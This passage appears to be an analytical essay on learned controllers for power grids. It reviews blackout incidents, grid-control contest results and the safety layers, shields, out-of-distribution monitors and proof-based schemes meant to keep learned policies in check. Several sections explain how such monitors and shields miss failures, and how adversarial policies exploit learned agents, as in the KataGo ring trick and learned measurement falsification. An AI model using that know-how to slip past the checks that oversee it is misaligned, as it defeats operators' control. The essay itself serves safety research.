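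The measurements were also poor. The voltage on the higher-voltage side of the Granada transformer was 417.9 kV, within the normal European range. The dangerous rise was on the lower-voltage side. According to EPRI, fast changes on the 400 kV grid led to overvoltage there and triggered the protection. Grid operators could barely observe rooftop solar. Even afterwards, according to Digital Substation, there were too few high-resolution instruments to reconstruct the oscillations fully.

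A simulator built from the official rules would also have misled the agent, because its plants would have stayed connected at voltages where real ones tripped. The agent might still have helped. If it were rewarded for keeping voltage close to nominal, like the one in *Imitation Game*, it would have tried to bring 417.9 kV down even without knowing about the faulty settings. Zhu and Liu's designed rule would also have acted to lower the voltage.

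In South Australia, an agent trained in a simulator without the counter would have had no basis for predicting that the wind farms would respond differently to the next dip after surviving several. Its best chance to act was in the few seconds when their output fell. It could have cut off some consumers as soon as imports from Victoria surged, even without identifying the cause. Here too, engineers could write a rule that reacts to the surge.

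Britain had too little backup power in reserve. An agent could not have released more than was available, but one that managed reserves in advance might have bought more. To do so because it foresaw this kind of failure, it would have needed a simulator in which lightning could disrupt the Hornsea wind farm's controls, which the farm's engineers had not anticipated.

The Virginia case would have been the easiest to prevent. More than 15 seconds passed between the second and third dips, and an agent only had to delay the next attempt to restore the line. But an agent trained before July 2024 would probably have practised on simulated data centres that stayed connected, so it would not have learned that waiting helps. Once the counter was known, engineers could change the timing themselves, and NERC advises them to account for the loss of data-centre load when they configure these attempts.

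These four cases support fast automatic control, shared settings and better measurements more strongly than they support learning in particular. None clearly required the kind of combined response that is hardest to write as a rule.

### The faults that nobody hears about

These four incidents were chosen because something went wrong, so they can't show how often designed control fails. The lightning strike that led to Britain's power cut was one of many that hit the grid that day, and the operator described such strikes as routine. Even during the incidents, much of the designed equipment worked. In the 2024 Virginia incident, line protection detected and cleared all six faults, each within 66 milliseconds.

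The failure rate is the number of faults that spread divided by the number that protection handled. If a grid has 2,000 faults a year and one spreads into a blackout every ten years, protection fails once in 20,000 cases. A list of blackouts contains that one failure and none of the 19,999 successes, so it can't be fairly compared with a learning agent's average score in a simulator, which includes ordinary runs.

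Blackout lists also leave out failures that happened to do little harm. For years before the blackout in Spain, the grid operator had been counting power plants that tripped on overvoltage. Each of those trips could have helped someone find a wrong setting while the rest of the grid could still absorb the loss. The expert panel now recommends that grid operators investigate every unexpected disconnection, even when no consumer notices it.

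## Do learning agents cope with events absent from their training?

Unlike designed controls, learning agents for transmission grids have hardly any record in real emergencies, so the evidence about them comes from simulators. When a familiar kind of fault happens at an unfamiliar time in these simulations, the best learned policies do about as well as good written rules and decide much faster. Few tests have included a kind of event that was missing from training, and the agents did badly in most of them.

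### The contest and its simulator

RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, started the Learning to Run a Power Network contests (L2RPN) in 2019 to find out whether reinforcement learning could help control rooms. Contestants submit an agent that runs a grid in RTE's open-source simulator, Grid2Op. Each step covers five minutes, and a scenario usually lasts between a week and a month.

The agent's main job is to keep every line below its thermal limit. It can disconnect and reconnect lines and, in later contests, change what power plants produce. It can also split a substation. Each substation has two busbars, the metal bars to which lines, generators and consumers connect. When everything is connected to one bar, the substation is a single node. Moving some connections to the other bar turns the substation into two nodes and changes the paths that power takes through the grid. Van der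 Sar, Zocca and Bhulai explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that this costs almost nothing, whereas grid operators have to pay power plants to change their output. But choosing a change is difficult because there are so many options. The 36-substation grid of one 2020 contest allowed 66,918 such changes, and a single substation accounted for almost 98 percent of them.

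A line that stays overloaded for three steps in a row disconnects. The agent may change only one substation and one line per step, and it loses as soon as any generator or consumer is cut off. Before acting, it can use the simulator to predict an action's effects over the next five minutes. The prediction relies on forecasts, so it isn't always right.

Since 2020, many of the tasks have included an opponent, a program that disconnects lines without warning. On the 36-substation grid, the opponent chooses more or less at random from ten of the 59 lines. Scores range from −100 for an immediate blackout to 100. An agent that does no better than taking no action gets 0, and one that completes every scenario gets 80, with up to 20 more points for reducing energy losses.

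Learning agents are usually compared with a designed greedy agent. When a line approaches its limit, the greedy agent simulates every permitted action and picks the one that minimizes the load on the most heavily loaded line. No one has proved that this keeps the grid safe, so these comparisons test how well rules and learned policies cope but do not measure the value of guarantees.

### Who won, and by what method

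Both winners of the first contest, on a grid with 14 substations, used deep reinforcement learning (DRL). In 2020 the organisers added the opponent in one task, and a larger grid with more renewable power in another. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) reports that the earlier agents could not solve either task, and contestants had to develop new ones. This is one of the few cases in which agents faced new kinds of conditions after they were finished.

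The winning entry of 2020 used a neural network to propose actions and the simulator to choose among them. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2024) reports that in each task, four of the top five entries combined learning with simulation and the other used only rules. In 2021, a greedy agent that chose from 208 actions came second.

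The strongest result for learning came in 2022, on a grid with 118 substations. The winners added tree search, the method AlphaZero uses for board games. The agent tries an action in the simulator, then possible next actions, and spends most of its effort on the sequences that look promising. It can therefore find a useful pair of actions that a greedy agent would miss because the first achieves nothing by itself. The winners had first cut the list of actions to 2,000 by brute force, and they used a separate optimiser to adjust power plants when switching wasn't enough.

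The second- and third-placed entries did not use learning. The runners-up searched 314 actions by brute force and added an optimiser. They had also tried learning agents but got no better results. The third-placed team's agent chose from 1,000 random combinations of line switching and changes in generation, using whichever reduced the highest line load most. Much of the winners' success may therefore have come from the search.

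When the organisers repeated the contest in 2023, the French company La Javaness won with an agent that had learned first by imitating rules and then by DRL, again with an optimiser for the power plants. Artelys came second with a very similar design. La Javaness had selected its agent's actions with three search programs. One looked for remedies for ordinary overloads, another for remedies after an attack on a line, and the third for actions that would soften a future attack. The team had therefore planned for line attacks, much as the designers of a rule-based system would.

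### Learned policies against written rules

Lehna and colleagues made the fairest early comparison, because their rule-based and learned agents used the same actions. For the rule-based agent, they improved an entry that had come second in 2020 by adding rules that preferred actions that would keep the grid stable even if another line failed, and that returned the grid to its original layout when loads were low. For the learned agent, they trained a neural network to imitate the rule-based one, then trained it further by DRL.

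Both agents ran 24 scenarios with 30 random seeds. The rule-based agent averaged 48.90 and the learned agent 49.12. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 85 percent of the time. Better rules had raised the rule-based agent's score by more than ten points, from 38.44, so design mattered far more here than learning. The learned agent's clear advantage was speed. Like the rule-based agent, it tested its proposals in the simulator before acting, so strictly speaking it was a hybrid.

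Lehna and colleagues also mention that the original learned agent, which scored 52.42 in the contest, performed poorly with all 30 seeds on a newer version of Grid2Op. The original rules still scored 38.44 on that version, compared with 44.69 in the contest. The paper doesn't explain the learned agent's failure, which could be due to an ordinary software incompatibility. If the cause was a small change in how the simulated grid behaves, the failure would be a striking example of distribution shift.

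De Jong and colleagues trained a network purely by imitation, without any DRL, on the 14-substation grid. It had two designed teachers. One was greedy. The other, the N-1 agent, simulated each action together with the loss of each of several lines, and chose the action whose worst case was mildest. The opponent then cut a line twice a day, for four hours each time:

| Agent | Days completed | Average time per decision |
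|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 46.6% | – |
| Greedy rules | 81.8% | 0.68 s |
| N-1 rules | 92.4% | 4.7 s |
| Network alone | 86.3% | 0.0006 s |
| Network, with each action checked in the simulator | 89.6% | 0.011 s |
| Same, with greedy rules when a line is overloaded | 93.8% | 0.033 s |
| Same, with N-1 rules when a line is overloaded | 95.2% | 0.093 s |

The N-1 agent could not handle a grid with a line already missing, so the greedy rules replaced it during each outage. The network alone beat its greedy teacher but failed on almost twice as many days as the N-1 rules. The combination in the last row did better than either teacher. De Jong and colleagues suspect that the network's tendency to ignore rare actions helped it, since an action that works in many situations is more likely to work in a slightly different one.

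The opponent chose these outages from six lines, and the training data included whole days with each of those lines out of service, so only the timing and length of the outages were new. The grid has 20 lines, so the test covered 6 of the 20 possible single outages and none of the 190 possible pairs. It also left out the hardest cases, because the opponent never disconnected lines on the low-voltage side of the grid. When most of those lines were out, the greedy agent had failed on nearly every day.

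### Harder tests and larger grids

In 2025, van der Sar and colleagues tested the greedy rules again on the 14-substation grid, this time against agents trained with PPO, the DRL algorithm that contestants have used most. Each scenario lasted 28 days. The figures are the average share of it that the grid survived:

| Agent | Without opponent | With opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 20.9% | 1.9% |
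| Greedy rules | 100% | 9.0% |
| DRL, trained without opponent | 87.3% | 4.7% |
| DRL, trained with opponent | 57.9% | 5.7% |

The third row is close to a direct test of the claim, because this agent was trained without attacks. Lines sometimes disconnected after an overload during its training, so a missing line wasn't completely new to it. Under attack, it kept the grid running for about 32 hours on average, compared with 13 hours for doing nothing and 61 for the greedy rules. Some of what it learned carried over, but it did much worse than those simple rules, which had access to a simulator. None of the agents completed a single scenario under attack.

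Van der Sar and colleagues then tried to improve the training. They first used curriculum training, in which the agent starts with an easier version of the task, here one with lenient line limits. This halved the training time but brought no gain once an opponent was present: the agent survived 5.69 percent of the scenario, compared with 5.74 percent without the curriculum. Limiting the agent to nine actions that experts had picked because they work well when lines are missing raised survival to 6.9 percent. Combining the most successful changes raised it to 8.6 percent, still short of the greedy rules.

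The greedy agent needed about 0.37 seconds per decision, and the DRL agents needed 0.002 to 0.004 seconds. The difference hardly matters on a small grid with five-minute steps, but on a large grid the greedy agent can't simulate every action in time, so someone has to shorten its list of actions.

*Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025) reports a combined system that does beat the greedy rules under attack. A greedy agent at each substation proposes a change, and a learned coordinator picks one of the proposals. The coordinator can learn which sequences of changes bring later benefits, where purely greedy choice is weak. A single learning agent for the whole grid again did worse than the greedy rules, which survived 7.7 percent of the time. The combined system's result was not fully reliable, because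 some training runs ended clearly below others. The opponent also attacked the same four lines in training and testing, so the result shows better planning for known faults, not a response to new ones.

Learning agents do poorly on larger grids. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) tested standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms on tasks designed with grid operators. On 14 substations without an opponent, the best agent kept the grid running for 99 percent of a month. With an opponent, the best agents kept it running for 29 percent of the month on 36 substations and 28 percent on 118. These agents had help from two written rules, to do nothing while all lines are well below their limits and to restore the original layout afterwards. Without the rules, the same algorithm kept the two grids running for 6 and 4 percent of the month, respectively.

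The opponent explains at most part of this. On a version of the 118-substation grid with planned maintenance but no opponent, the best agent survived only 19 percent of the month. The number of possible actions seems to be at least as much of a problem as unexpected events. Marchesini and colleagues also stopped all training after 48 hours, so longer training might give better results.

### Does practice against an opponent help?

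If agents fail because they have never faced attacks, the obvious remedy is to attack them during training. Attacker and defender training does this, and the 2021 study whose agent had no blackouts in ten test episodes is weak evidence that it works.

Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025), in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, tested training with an opponent on a grid with five substations. They kept two of the hardest of their 20 sets of consumption and generation data for testing. They measured how many training steps an agent needed before it could complete a set and never fail it in later checks. On the two test sets, their best design needed about 1.5 million steps when trained without an opponent and about 0.12 million when trained with one.

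The direction of this result is convincing, but the size of the gap is less so. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues ran each design five times and counted a run that never became reliable as 6 million steps. One such run adds 1.2 million steps to the average, so a single failure could explain most of the difference. They also tested the agents on new consumption and generation data, but without an opponent. The study therefore shows that practice with outages makes an agent steadier in ordinary operation, but not that the agent can cope with a disturbance it has never practised.

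Van der Sar and colleagues found almost the opposite on a grid with 14 substations. Training with the opponent improved survival under attack only from 4.7 to 5.7 percent, and it reduced survival in calm conditions from 87 to 58 percent. A likely reason is that the attacks were too strong for an untrained agent. If the grid collapses after a day or two in nearly every training run, the agent gets almost no training on the rest of the month. De Mol and colleagues avoided this by cutting their training scenarios into two-day pieces.

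### False measurements

In all these tests, the agent at least received correct information about the grid. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, left the grid alone and falsified what the agent could see. They used the curriculum agent that Lehna and colleagues had developed, on the 14-substation grid. Its published training includes line outages but no false measurements, so for this agent the disturbance was new in kind. Three programs supplied it:

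- One program imitated faulty instruments. It set a random measurement to zero or multiplied it by a random factor, and the error lasted half an hour on average.
- Another changed all the measurements by up to 10 percent at every step, in whatever direction made the agent's preferred action look worse.
- The last was itself a learning agent. It learned when to interfere and whether to blank out a value, replace it with a huge one or shift the measurements slightly.

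The agent coped well with the first two. Even when the chance of a new instrument fault was 80 percent at every step, its reward and survival time stayed above 90 percent of normal. Against the learned attacker, both fell below 30 percent of normal. The instrument faults changed about 27 of the agent's actions in every 1,000 steps, and the learned attacker changed about 53. The attacker did far more than twice the damage by changing about twice as many actions, which suggests that it had found the moments when a mistake matters most.

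The study also offers a way to measure resilience separately from robustness. Robustness is measured by the loss of reward and survival time under disturbance and by the number of changed actions. For resilience, Tjhay and colleagues compare a disturbed run with an undisturbed one, measuring how long performance takes to fall to its lowest point and how long it then takes to reach its next high point. On a similar measure, which tracks how far the grid's condition departs from normal, recovery took about a day after random faults and at least three and a half days under the learned attacker.

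Recovery time is misleading by itself. Suppose one agent's performance drops from 100 to 40, climbs to 50 within five steps and stays there. Another's performance also drops to 40 but returns to 100 after 200 steps. The first agent has the shorter recovery time, although it never returns to 100. Tjhay and colleagues therefore also report the lowest and highest levels reached. Recovery time also can't be measured for a grid that has blacked out.

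The experiment did not include a rule-based agent under the same conditions. A greedy agent given false measurements would also choose badly, so the experiment shows a weakness in this learned policy, but not that written rules would do better.

### What was new in each test

| Test | What the agent trained on | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehna and colleagues | Outages, with attention to the lines the opponent attacks | Timing | Level with the best rules |
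| De Jong and colleagues | Whole days with one of six lines out | Timing and length | Between the two sets of rules; ahead of both when combined with them |
| Van der Sar and colleagues, no opponent in training | Normal operation and overloads | Attacks, largely new in kind | Survived about half as long as the greedy rules |
| De Mol and colleagues | Attacks on four lines | Timing | Learned coordinator ahead of the greedy rules |
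| Marchesini and colleagues | The same kinds of outage as in the test | Timing | Poor on large grids |
| Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues | 18 sets of consumption and generation data | Two further sets | Completed both |
| Tjhay and colleagues | Correct measurements | False measurements, new in kind | Coped with random errors; failed against a learned attacker |

None of these tests could include an unknown unknown, because a researcher has to think of an event before programming it. A test can at most hide a kind of event from the agent and the people who train it, and only two rows come close to that. The evidence for attacker and defender training has the same gap, because no published result shows a trained defender facing a kind of disturbance that its attacker could not produce.

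### Trains and board games

A railway contest built on the Flatland simulator requires agents to bring many trains to their destinations on a shared network while trains break down at random and block the track. A team of planning researchers won the 2020 contest with a program that used no learning, well ahead of the best learning entry. The program, described in *Scalable Rail Planning and Replanning* (2021), planned a path for every train. After a breakdown, it kept the trains in their planned order at each point of the track so that they could not block each other permanently, and it replanned routes where that saved time. Breakdowns were a known kind of event, and the rule about train order handles them whenever and wherever they occur.

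An instructive failure of learned policies comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) describes an attacker, trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, that won more than 97 percent of its games. The attacker was a poor player by ordinary standards. It induced KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late. Human players learned to beat KataGo the same way, and the method also worked against other Go programs.

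The KataGo result is directly relevant to attacker and defender training, which was inspired by AlphaGo. KataGo had played millions of games against an opponent that improved along with it, but that opponent never tried this strategy, so neither side learned to answer it. Simulator errors did not cause this failure, because a computer can reproduce the rules of Go exactly. A grid agent could have the same kind of gap in its experience, and errors in its simulator would add to the problem.

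*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) tested three defences: training KataGo on positions that people had built to show the ring trick, repeating many rounds of attack and retraining, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the old attack, but newly trained attackers beat every one of them, mostly with variations of the same trick. Training against known attacks had corrected particular mistakes but left the general weakness in place.

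The results from Go count most heavily against relying on learned policies where sabotage is a concern, because attackers, unlike storms, search for weaknesses. The instrument faults in Tjhay and colleagues' study are a better guide to accidents, and the learned policy performed well despite them.

### The simulator's blind spots

A learning agent can practise only what the designers of its simulator included. In the L2RPN contests, the Grid2Op simulator handles voltage control and balances generation with consumption, so even an agent with a perfect score would have had no practice with voltage control, the problem that blacked out Spain and Portugal. Grid2Op also does not model wind farms that count voltage dips or consumers that switch to backup power after the third dip.

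Marchesini and colleagues list more differences between Grid2Op and real grids. Grid2Op's consumption and generation data are realistic but synthetic. Real transmission grids are larger, with hundreds or thousands of buses. The simulated opponent cuts random lines, but an operator has to be ready for the loss of any component. When a line stays overloaded, the simulator disconnects it, whereas operators would do almost anything to keep an overload from lasting that long. Grid2Op's developers built it to make one hard problem accessible to researchers, so these simplifications are reasonable, but a policy can come to depend on any of them.

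Designed agents have the same weakness when they rely on the same simulator. The greedy rules and the tree search both choose actions by simulating them, so neither would account for a data centre's dip counter that the simulator leaves out. Once the counter is known, an engineer can write a rule for it, or add it to the simulator and retrain the agent. Until then, neither approach has an advantage unless its response works whatever the cause. Some written rules do work this way, such as the voltage controller that halves its step when the voltage starts to swing. A learned policy may too, but only testing can show whether it does.

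### Randomised simulators and learning in service

Supporters of learning agents have a good answer to part of this objection. Engineers don't need an exact simulator if they train the agent in thousands of different inexact ones, a method called domain randomisation. Each training run uses new values for quantities that nobody knows precisely, such as the strength of a line, the delay of a message or the voltage at which a plant disconnects. The agent may then handle the real grid as one more variation.

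In the one-bus grid, V = 1 + Xq + w. Suppose an agent has trained only with X = 0.5 and has learned to change its reactive power q by −0.10 when the voltage is 1.05, which brings the voltage to 1.00. On a grid where X is 2.5, the same action lowers the voltage from 1.05 to 0.80, far outside the band.

An agent that has trained with many values of X can't assume any one of them. If it has a memory, it can learn to make a small change first and observe the effect. Suppose it changes q by −0.01 and the voltage falls from 1.05 to 1.025. Then X is 0.025 / 0.01 = 2.5, and another −0.01 brings the voltage to 1.00. If the voltage falls only to 1.045, X is 0.5, and the agent needs a further −0.09 to reach 1.00. Training can discover this procedure without anyone programming it, because it earns more reward than any fixed response.

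Learning agents can adapt to some events absent from their training, and the best-known evidence comes from a robot hand. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a policy entirely in simulation while varying friction, weights, sizes and many other quantities. The policy then controlled a real hand, and it kept working when researchers put a rubber glove on the hand or tied some of its fingers together, neither of which it had practised. It was far from reliable, however, and solved the hardest scrambles in only about a fifth of attempts. Dropping a cube is also harmless, unlike many failures in critical infrastructure.

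The agent in the one-bus example adapts because every change there acts through X or the outside push w. Engineers also have to decide what to vary in training, and how widely. Randomising the voltages at which plants disconnect would have prepared an agent for the wrong settings in Spain, but only if the engineers had included values below the official limits. Varying those voltages, however widely, would not have simulated a dip counter. Domain randomisation therefore works best for known kinds of event of unexpected size, and for unexpected causes that act through a quantity the engineers varied. Designed adaptive controllers achieve roughly the same, although a learned policy may handle many more quantities at once.

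The other reply is to let the agent keep learning in service, where it would encounter events the simulator lacks. This could work in principle, but major failures are too rare and too fast to learn from directly. South Australia's wind farms cut their output in less than seven seconds, and the state had no second blackout of that kind, so an agent that needs thousands of examples would have had only one.

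Small events are more promising to learn from. An agent or an engineer could have used the overvoltage trips that Spain's grid operator counted before the blackout to correct a simulator's disconnection voltages, and then trained or tested against the corrected version. This could be done between emergencies, without experiments on a live grid. Someone would have to record the voltage at which each plant tripped, and the owners would have to share that information with whoever maintains the simulator.

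## Does a hybrid's guarantee hold in an unforeseen event?

A hybrid's guarantee holds in an unforeseen event only if the event's effects stay within the model behind the guarantee. Critics think this defeats the case for hybrids. Shields, Simplex switches and even the monotone voltage policy rely on some model of how the grid responds. An unforeseen event is by definition missing from such models, so a hybrid's safety layer seems to have the same weakness as a designed system.

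*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) describes a hybrid whose policy keeps learning on the real machine, partly to learn to tolerate unknown unknowns, while a verified backup controller keeps the machine safe. But engineers derive that backup from a physical model, so an event that the model leaves out could disable the backup just when the policy is performing poorly.

Supporters of hybrids can reply, as designers of adaptive controllers do, that a model may set limits on an event's effects without listing its causes. Some limits also come from the equipment itself. In *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*, Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026) use a physical calculation to keep a learned policy's actions within the constraints of soft open points, which are power-electronic links between feeders. Such constraints probably stay valid in most grid emergencies, but the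 safety of the method as a whole depends on probabilistic bounds.

### One push on three grids

The one-bus grid, V = 1 + Xq + d, shows what can happen when a model is wrong. Suppose the safety layer's model has X = 0.5. The model also includes nearby solar plants that disconnect if the voltage is above 1.05 pu for two steps in a row, and their disconnection would raise the voltage by another 0.10 pu. If the model predicts that the learned policy's proposal would take the voltage outside the 0.90 to 1.10 pu band or make the plants disconnect, the layer uses a fallback instead, Zhu and Liu's rule with a step size of 1. If X really is 0.5, the fallback halves the deviation at each step, so it prevents the disconnection for every constant d of up to 0.10.

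A push of 0.08 now raises the voltage to 1.08 while the device is idle:

| Situation | Real X | Policy proposes q = | Model predicts V = | Fallback sets q = | Real voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grid matches the model | 0.5 | +0.10 | 1.13 | −0.08 | 1.04 |
| The grid has lost a line | 1.0 | +0.10 | 1.13 | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Operators have connected an extra line | 0.2 | −0.40 | 0.88 | −0.08 | 1.064, then about 1.15 |

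When the grid matches the model, the push is outside only the policy's training range, which went up to 0.05. The policy responds absurdly by proposing to inject reactive power, but the guarantee holds, as it would for any other proposal.

After the loss of a line, X is twice the value in the model. The table shows the fallback working even better than predicted, but this was luck, because the proof did not ensure it. If X had risen to 2.5, the fallback would have driven the voltage to 0.88 and then to 1.18. The safety layer could also have let a harmful action through. For a proposal of −0.30, it would have predicted a harmless voltage of 0.93, but the real voltage would have been 0.78.

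The extra line makes the device weaker than the model assumes. Suppose the policy has adapted to this after its small adjustments earlier in the day barely moved the voltage. It proposes −0.40, which would bring the voltage to exactly 1.00 and keep the solar plants connected. The safety layer predicts a voltage of 0.88 and blocks the action. The fallback lowers the voltage only to 1.064, so the solar plants disconnect and the voltage jumps to about 1.15.

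The outcome also depends on what replaces a blocked action. A layer that chose the nearest permitted action would have set q to −0.36, giving a safe voltage of 1.008 on the grid with the extra line. On the grid that had lost a line, the same correction would have dropped the voltage to 0.72, whereas the fallback would have brought it to 1.00. Staying close to the policy's proposal helps only if the policy represents the situation more accurately than the model does.

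### What experiments support

Experiments support the claim that a safety layer can protect a policy from events that are new to the policy but not to the layer. Damare and colleagues' microgrid stayed safe in all 19 cases in which the neural network alone failed. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) used Grid2Op to test a shield that simulates each proposed action one step ahead and replaces any that would overload a line. When Malik forced a line out of service, an unprotected policy lasted fewer than 50 steps on average. A two-level policy with the shield consistently survived the whole run of up to 200 steps.

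This result is limited because the shield used the same simulator that produced the outages, so its model always showed which line was out, and no event could fall outside that model. The shield also guaranteed less than Malik claims. In normal operation, a learned policy with the shield lasted 187.6 steps on average, and an agent that chose randomly among actions judged safe lasted 102.1. If the shield had enforced safety at every step, all these runs should have lasted 200. The shield checks only one step ahead, so it can, like the discriminator, miss a failure that has already become unavoidable.

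For events outside the model, the evidence consists of arguments like the arithmetic above and incidents with purely designed equipment. In 2024, Virginia's grid was lucky to survive a loss of demand that planners had not prepared for. South Australia's dip counters are closer to the blocked rescue, because they shut down wind turbines that the grid needed and that could probably have kept running. In AI Frontiers, David Dalrymple describes a similar problem, in which a rule that stops an AI system from shutting down a power plant during high demand could also prevent a necessary emergency shutdown.

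The safety layer probably blocks far more mistakes than actions that would have helped. Learned policies mostly did badly when simulator tests included a new kind of event, so an unusual action proposed in an unfamiliar situation is more likely to be a mistake than a good new solution. This is a good reason to keep the safety layer, even though it will sometimes do harm.

### Detecting an unfamiliar situation

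The main remedy is to detect unfamiliar situations, then hand control to people or enter a safe mode. Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, built a monitor to detect such situations for an agent that defends a computer network. The agent is neurosymbolic, meaning it combines learned parts with explicit rules. A written decision structure selects the next task, and learned policies make some of the choices.

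The simulated network has 13 machines, including a server that the attacker wants to disrupt. An attacker called Meander takes over one part of the network at a time, while another, B_line, knows the layout and heads straight for the server. The monitor works as follows:

1. The trained agent plays 10,000 episodes of 100 steps against one attacker. A program records every transition, which consists of the network's state, the agent's action and the state that followed.
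2. The monitor calculates how frequent each transition is in this record. Samaddar and colleagues use a probabilistic neural network for this, but it works much like a large lookup table.
3. In operation, the monitor looks up the latest transition after every step. If its frequency is not above a chosen threshold, the monitor reports an unfamiliar situation.

Samaddar and colleagues first tested the monitor against attackers it already knew, so nearly every alarm was a false one. They counted the episodes with at least one alarm:

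| Threshold | Meander: episodes with an alarm, out of 1,000 | B_line: episodes with an alarm, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 782 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

They therefore set the threshold to 0, so the monitor reacts only to transitions that never occurred in the record. At one step every five minutes, the monitor would raise a false alarm against Meander about once every three weeks. With the next higher threshold, it would raise at least one about every eight hours.

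In the next test, the attacker switched from Meander to B_line partway through an episode. The monitor raised an alarm one step later. The agent restored the affected machine to a known safe state, then changed to the policy it had learned against B_line. Each episode had at most two unfamiliar transitions. Without the restoring step, the network kept moving into unfamiliar states even after the agent changed policies.

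Samaddar and colleagues then made B_line an unknown attacker by deleting everything the agent had learned about it. They report that the monitor still detected the switch promptly, but there were many more unfamiliar transitions because the agent had no suitable policy to change to. They give no miss rate for this test. An attacker that used only familiar steps in a new order could escape a monitor that checks one transition at a time. The researchers aimed to hand unfamiliar situations to human experts, but the response they tested was to restore a machine automatically.

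Restoring a clean copy works for computers, but a power grid has no clean copy to restore. Its states are also continuous, so a voltage of exactly 1.0637 pu has probably never occurred before. Engineers would therefore have to sort measurements into intervals. Narrow intervals would make almost every reading unfamiliar, and wide ones would hide real changes.

A grid monitor could instead compare each measured voltage with the predicted one. After the extra line is added, the model predicts that the fallback will bring the voltage to 1.04. The monitor would detect the error when the measured voltage is 1.064, but by then the solar plants are disconnecting. To help in time, it would have to detect the change from the small adjustments earlier in the day, as the policy did.

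An alarm also doesn't indicate whether the novelty matters. In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues distinguish novelties that make a task impossible until the agent understands them, those that make a particular action fail, those that help, and those that are only a nuisance. Operators who receive an alarm for every nuisance will soon stop trusting the monitor. Goel and colleagues also point out that how an agent represents the world strictly limits which novelties it can capture. For example, a monitor that reads only voltages can't detect an intruder who hasn't yet changed any.

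Even a correct and timely alarm helps only if control can pass to something safe. In Simplex systems, the safe controller typically stops the machine or performs a conventional safe operation, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A grid can't just stop the way a train can. People can take over when changes develop over minutes or hours, but not in the last seconds of a collapse like the Iberian one.

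### Conformal prediction

Engineers can also use conformal prediction to attach a probability to the predictions of any predictor, including a neural network, without a model of how it works. Suppose a program predicts a bus voltage, and engineers have 99 past predictions and the actual voltages. They sort the 99 errors by size and find that the 95th smallest is 0.012 pu. The next error will then be at most 0.012 pu with a probability of at least 95 percent.

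If the new case comes from the same conditions as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the cases, including the new one, would not change their probabilities.

An unforeseen event breaks this condition. If all 99 cases come from a grid with X = 0.5 and the grid then loses a line, the voltage after the fallback's first action is 1.00 instead of the predicted 1.04. This error of 0.04 is more than three times the bound, and similar errors will recur while the line is out. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a shift in conditions can invalidate the data behind a safety threshold even while operation is still safe.

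The 95 percent guarantee is also an average over all cases. A predictor could meet it and still be wrong in every storm, provided storms make up less than 5 percent of the data. Higher confidence requires more past cases, at least 9,999 for a bound that holds with 99.99 percent probability. Adaptive versions widen the bound after each miss, which restores the average over time but does not prevent the first miss.

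*A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems*, a project that seeks probabilistic guarantees for teams of agents, predicts that unfamiliar situations will be more likely and more severe for teams than for single agents. The project plans to use cheap, realistic simulation data, so its guarantees will depend on how closely the simulator matches the real world.

### Dalrymple's case for proofs

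Dalrymple wants mathematical proofs for AI that controls power grids, because tests cover only a tiny fraction of possible situations. In his plan, an AI system produces a controller for a particular grid and a proof that the controller will keep the grid within set limits. A separate program checks the proof before anyone installs the controller. Operators then continuously monitor whether the real grid still matches the mathematical model used in the proof.

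Dalrymple asks for guarantees that hold "under all conditions, including edge cases we haven't explicitly anticipated", but concedes that a proof applies only while the grid is consistent with the model. These can both be true if the model's limits on effects are broad enough to cover effects from causes nobody thought of. For any event beyond those limits, Dalrymple's plan depends on the monitor and on what happens after it raises an alarm.

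Dalrymple set up the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to develop this approach. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency stopped looking for a team to develop the machine learning because AI had advanced so quickly that many of the necessary abilities would soon be available anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency later dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, which include grid control, but let existing projects finish.

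Under Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026 (*Safeguarded AI*), the £18 million meant for machine learning goes to tools for modelling and proof instead. Cybersecurity comes first, and ARIA now invites teams to write security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will then attack that software. Energy remains one of many possible applications. For physical systems, Ammann envisages a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a proof about all three together. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

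The programme has therefore not yet tested Dalrymple's argument on a working grid. The University of Oxford project it funded to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries ended in May 2026. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists as the main results a learning method for coordinating large numbers of such devices and a way for AI data centres to help stabilise grid frequency, but it lists no safety proof.

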